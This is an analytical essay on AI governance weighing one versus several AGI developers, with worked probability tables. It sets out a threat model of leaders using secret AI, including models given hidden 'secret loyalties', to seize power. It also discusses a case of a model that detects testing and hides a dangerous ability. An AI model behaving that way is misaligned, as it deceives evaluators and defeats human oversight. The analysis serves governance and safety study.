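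A national project might also employ more people than the companies it replaced. In one example from the discussion, a project with 1,000 employees replaces three labs with 100 each. If each employee had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights, the probability of at least one leak would rise from 26 to 63 per cent.

The comparison also depends on how much security is needed. One participant expected that the American government could protect two to five projects to a very high standard. If so, the need to guard the weights is a reason to have few developers, but not to have only one.

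### Safety findings reach every team

A single developer would pay for safety research that separate companies would each leave to the others. But the results might not reach every team, because a project guards its secrets partly by hiding them from its own staff. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, a post for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo (2025) expects that only a few teams, the leadership and the security staff would know what the latest systems could do. The barriers that stop spies from moving between teams also keep warnings from spreading. A single project therefore has to give up some of its advantage in sharing findings to get the full advantage in security.

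A single project also has only one management, so if it rejects a safety researcher's concerns, the researcher cannot take them to a competitor. If the project chooses the wrong method, nobody else will be funding an alternative.

Commenters on the Forethought note disagreed about whether centralisation had held back nuclear fusion. One argued that public money went mainly to ever larger tokamaks, a type of ring-shaped reactor, for about half a century, while better designs may have gone undiscovered. Another replied that the magnets and materials needed for fusion did not exist in the 1960s, so the difficulty of fusion may have led to centralisation rather than the reverse.

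### A monopolist can afford to wait

A single developer could stop to study a warning sign without being overtaken by a domestic rival. A government that wanted a pause would also need to persuade or compel only one organisation.

A monopolist may not wait, even though it can. In *Racing to Ruin*'s model, even a firm with no rival keeps advancing until the risk outweighs the extra profit. Suppose the next step would raise its profits by 30 per cent but carries a 20 per cent chance of ending them for good. If it takes the step, its expected profits are 1.3 × 0.8, or 1.04 times what they are now, so it goes ahead.

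The public might choose differently. Suppose the same step raised everyone else's benefits by only 5 per cent, and a disaster would end those benefits too. With a 0.8 chance of avoiding disaster, their expected benefits would fall to 1.05 × 0.8, or 0.84 times the present level. An owner without rivals is not under competitive pressure to hurry, but may still ignore other people's losses when deciding whether to take the step.

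### Whether one safe system is enough

Another argument for a single developer compares building AGI to drawing a ball from an urn of safe and unsafe systems. More projects mean more draws, and the commenter who proposed the comparison thinks one unsafe system would be enough for a catastrophe, because destroying is easier than protecting. A reply in *Should there be just one western AGI project* argued that more projects also raise the chance that at least one developer is responsible. That developer might solve the safety problem and share the solution, or produce convincing evidence of a danger that the others had ignored.

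The table shows how far apart these views are if each project independently has a 40 per cent chance of building a safe system.

| Projects | At least one is safe | All are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 16% |
| 5 | 92% | 1% |

The middle column matters if one safe system can protect the world from the unsafe ones, and otherwise the last column does. The table assumes that competition does not make each project less careful, an assumption that favours larger numbers of developers.

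The argument for more projects depends on what a successful developer would share. The critic expected companies to guard any solution as valuable intellectual property, and thought persuading the leading developers might gain only one to three years before others caught up. The participant who defended several projects expected one good developer to outweigh the bad ones for the next few years, but thought this could easily reverse once AI could design weapons that could end the world. After further discussion, this participant still thought two projects were probably better than one, but also thought two were better than six.

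### What a monopolist would withhold

A monopolist can keep its best model to itself without losing customers, as a developer with close rivals would. One commenter objected that a monopolist would still have a strong reason to sell access, because it could charge far more than the access cost to provide. The reply was that it could sell weaker models at a high price and use the strongest to extend its lead.

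The figures in the following example are invented. Using the strongest model only for internal research is worth 30 to its developer, and the other figures are earnings from sales.

| | Sells its strongest model | Keeps it and sells an older one |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 100 | 80 + 30 = 110 |
| A rival sells an equally strong model | 50 | 10 + 30 = 40 |

The monopolist gives up only 20 in sales by keeping the model, while the developer with a rival gives up 40.

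Several developers might also all decide not to sell. Suppose that each would have to spend $10 million on customer support and monitoring before selling a model. A sole seller would take in $100 million, but if two or more sold, competition would eliminate their profits from sales and each would lose its $10 million. They would all rather nobody sold than several did. But if nobody is selling, any one of them can gain $90 million by starting to sell, so holding back is not a Nash equilibrium. They could all hold back only if each believed that the others would punish it for selling by selling too, at a cost to themselves. The commenter who suggested the example thought this was unlikely in practice.

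Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview despite competition, but within months outsiders could study what such systems could do using a similar model from Z.ai. A sole developer could keep a restriction in place for as long as it liked. This could protect the public from a dangerous model or deny them a useful one, and they would have little evidence of which was happening.

A single developer has less reason to hide its capabilities than one with close domestic rivals, because publishing them is less likely to alarm competitors and speed up a domestic race. But the market would not pressure it to publish, and it may still want secrecy. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to fear a public backlash, a shutdown and foreign enemies as well as competitors.

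### From hidden capability to a seizure of power

Kokotajlo guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. The same delay hides more progress as research speeds up. If a developer works twice as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic, nine months of secrecy hides as much as 18 months once did.

A small group could turn such a gap into control of a country in several steps:

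1. AI takes over most of the project's research, so fewer people need to know about the newest models.
2. The leaders keep these models secret while using them to build stronger ones.
3. They ask the models for help with political strategy, lobbying, surveillance or cyberattacks. They may also give the models they sell *secret loyalties*, hidden biases towards their own interests.
4. When other people notice, they have no comparable AI with which to investigate or resist.

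The leaders need not plan this from the beginning. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who intend to give up their power but fear they will then face trial for earlier reckless decisions. They ask their AI how to avoid a trial, and its advice keeps them in control.

He also expects them to bring in the White House. A president who didn't know about the project might listen to a whistleblower and close it, but one who had already approved its secrecy might see the whistleblower as a traitor. Forethought adds that a single project would probably work more closely with the government than any one of several projects would, because the government has limited attention and there is only one president. The project and the government that should restrain it would then be less independent of each other.

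This sequence requires AI to give its owners a very large advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even a perfectly obedient AGI would do so. The sequence could also still happen with several developers. Forethought concedes that a chief executive in a fierce race might find it easier to justify skipping the internal checks that would catch a model's secret loyalty. But competitors would have the experts and similar models needed to look for such a loyalty.

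A government could also limit the leader's advantage directly. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best. Selling weights would reduce the leader's advantage but give more developers dangerous capabilities.

Kokotajlo would have the developer publish its internal models' test scores and its argument that they are safe, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to the models without releasing the weights. He once opposed such openness because he thought it would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. If so, disclosure would do little to speed them up, much as in Gan's model when labs have reached the limit on capability research.

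### Losing the comparison between firms

Outsiders can see when one developer is less careful than another, even though they often can't say how careful a developer should be. In Anthropic's tests, for example, the weakness of GLM-5.3's safeguards was clear partly because Claude's safeguards held up against the same techniques. If GLM-5.3 had been the only model of its kind, people might have concluded that safeguards don't work.

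Comparing developers also reveals practices that no test of a finished model would. Suppose three developers spend six, 12 and 14 weeks testing a new model. A regulator can ask the first why it needs only about half as long as the others. If that developer were the only one, six weeks would be the industry standard. The nuclear industry ranks its operators, which it could not do if there were only one.

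With a single developer, more depends on the judgement of the people inside. Kokotajlo expects that in a secret project, only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the newest systems were safe, and a similarly small group would decide which of their concerns to take seriously. Outside scientists couldn't point out errors in the project's safety arguments because they wouldn't have access to them.

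A single developer could recreate some of the comparison by giving two internal teams the same task, or by letting outside evaluators repeat its tests. But both teams would answer to the same leaders, who could stop the exercise if they disliked the results.

### Who would see what

A single project could take several forms, which differ in who could see inside:

| Form | Who could see the strongest models | Who probably could not |
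|---|---|---|
| Private monopoly | Executives, some staff and any evaluators they admit | Most investors, customers and officials |
| Government project | The president, a few officials and cleared staff | Most legislators, allied governments and the public |
| International consortium | Selected staff and officials from member countries | Other countries and the public |
| Merger of leaders | Selected staff from the former rivals | Smaller developers and most customers |

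A private monopoly might still be open to some outside scrutiny and influence. Hamish Low argues in *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm* that a leading developer depends on investors, chip makers, cloud companies and business customers. Each time it raises money, outsiders want to know what it is doing and can influence its decisions. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, its chief executive, in 2023, he could not have returned without Microsoft's support.

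This argument is strongest for a company that spends more than it earns. A monopolist with large profits would need less outside capital, so it would have less to explain to investors. Investors also tend to ask about revenue and costs, and the answers would not reveal that a model had learned to deceive its testers. Low himself expects these constraints to stop working once superintelligence exists.

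The Manhattan Project shows how few people can know about a government project. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Kokotajlo adds that Stalin was better informed about the project than Congress was.

In an international consortium, officials from several governments could check one another. One model is CERN, the European physics laboratory, but Bostrom points out that theft is not a concern in basic physics and would be in AGI. Staff could take what they learned back to secret national projects. Another model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation, which gave countries votes in proportion to their investment in the system and their use of it. The Soviet Union and other socialist countries still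 set up a competing system, Intersputnik.

If the leading developers merged, their staff could compare methods that they had kept secret from one another. This would be most useful at first, while the teams still worked differently. Later the merged company would settle on one approach, leaving neither its staff nor outsiders with different approaches to compare. The merger would also have to comply with competition law, unless the government exempted it.

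One proposal in *Should there be just one western AGI project* would centralise only part of the work. A single "Pre-Training Project" would train the basic models and test them for catastrophic risks, and more than five companies would adapt them and sell the results. These companies could compare the models' behaviour in use and would have a reason to report faults that harmed their customers. But they would not see how the project trained the models, or whether it was keeping a stronger one for itself. The project would have no products of its own, but it is unclear who could enforce its limits once it controlled the world's most powerful technology.

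### Bostrom's investment proposal

Bostrom proposes that private companies develop AGI under government regulation, with shares open to investors around the world. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. In the single-company version, governments could give the chosen company subsidies, hold back its competitors and let it buy them.

He argues that foreign shareholders would have less reason to race against a company or sabotage it, because they would share in its profits. He accepts that this would not currently be enough to make America's rivals give up their own projects, though it might make those projects smaller or less urgent.

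Bostrom also thinks shares would spread the benefits more evenly than a national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. If all Americans had equal stakes in a national project and nobody else had any, the coefficient for the world would be about 0.96. He estimates the figure for global share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, which is still very unequal.

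A company's founders can control it while owning few of its shares. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, ordinary shares carry one vote each and special shares carry 1,000 each. If the founders' special shares made up 1 per cent of all shares and the rest were ordinary shares held by others, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes.

Owning shares also gives people little information. Listed companies must publish accounts and disclose some risks, and whistleblower protections apply. But Bostrom treats these duties partly as a drawback, because they could reveal sensitive plans to competitors, and he mentions exemptions or a listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda as possible ways to reduce them. A company that did this could have millions of owners who knew little more than the public did. His proposal would therefore spread wealth more than it would expose hidden capabilities, unless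 regulators also put their own people inside the company, an option he discusses.

### A test case: a model that deceives its evaluators

Suppose a safety team discovers that its lab's newest model recognises when someone is testing it and hides a dangerous ability. The lab's other teams need to know so they can stop relying on the model, outside evaluators because their results may be worthless, and other developers because their models may do the same. A general warning reveals little, but a full account of how the behaviour arose could help a careless developer train a model to pass an audit.

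With one developer, every team could hear about a problem the same day, if internal secrecy allowed it. The developer could stop and study the problem without a domestic rival overtaking it, and a confidential report would not give a competitor a recipe. But outsiders would learn of the problem only if the leaders told them, someone leaked it or the law required a report. California's law covers some deception of this kind and would apply to a private monopoly, but probably not to a federal project. The officials who could order a federal project to disclose the problem might also be its sponsors.

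With three developers, the lab could warn both rivals directly, at little legal risk. The rivals could look for the same behaviour in their own models, and a second case would make it much harder to dismiss the behaviour as a peculiarity of one system. An evaluator that worked with all three developers could compare their models. The lab might still keep quiet, because customers could leave and rivals could move ahead while it paused.

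If there were twenty AGI developers, a discovery made by one would probably be made by others too, and one of them would be likely to publish it. If some of the twenty released their weights, university researchers could check the finding without anyone's permission. But a detailed account would also reach developers that wanted to fool an audit, and at least one of the twenty would probably continue its work despite the finding.

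The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Each developer has a 50 per cent chance of discovering the behaviour, a 40 per cent chance of telling the public if it does, and a 90 per cent chance of being willing to pause once it knows. All of these are independent.

| | One developer | Three | Twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one discovers it | 50% | 88% | almost 100% |
| The public learns of it | 20% | 49% | 99% |
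| All would pause if they knew | 90% | 73% | 12% |

In practice, developers use similar tests, so they may all miss the same behaviour. A single developer might also have a larger safety staff and a better chance of noticing the behaviour. If there were several developers, each could be less likely to disclose it for fear of losing customers.

A single developer looks safest if one deceptive system could cause a catastrophe by itself, because the last row then matters most. It looks worst if the greater danger is that the people in charge ignore or hide the discovery, because the public then needs to hear of it.

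Rules can change these figures as much as the number of developers does. If a monopolist had permanent outside evaluators who made 90 per cent of such discoveries public, the chance of the public learning of this one would rise from 20 to 45 per cent, almost as high as with three developers and no evaluators. If a law required all three developers to pause, their number would matter less. Forethought likewise thinks the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than whether there is one project or several.
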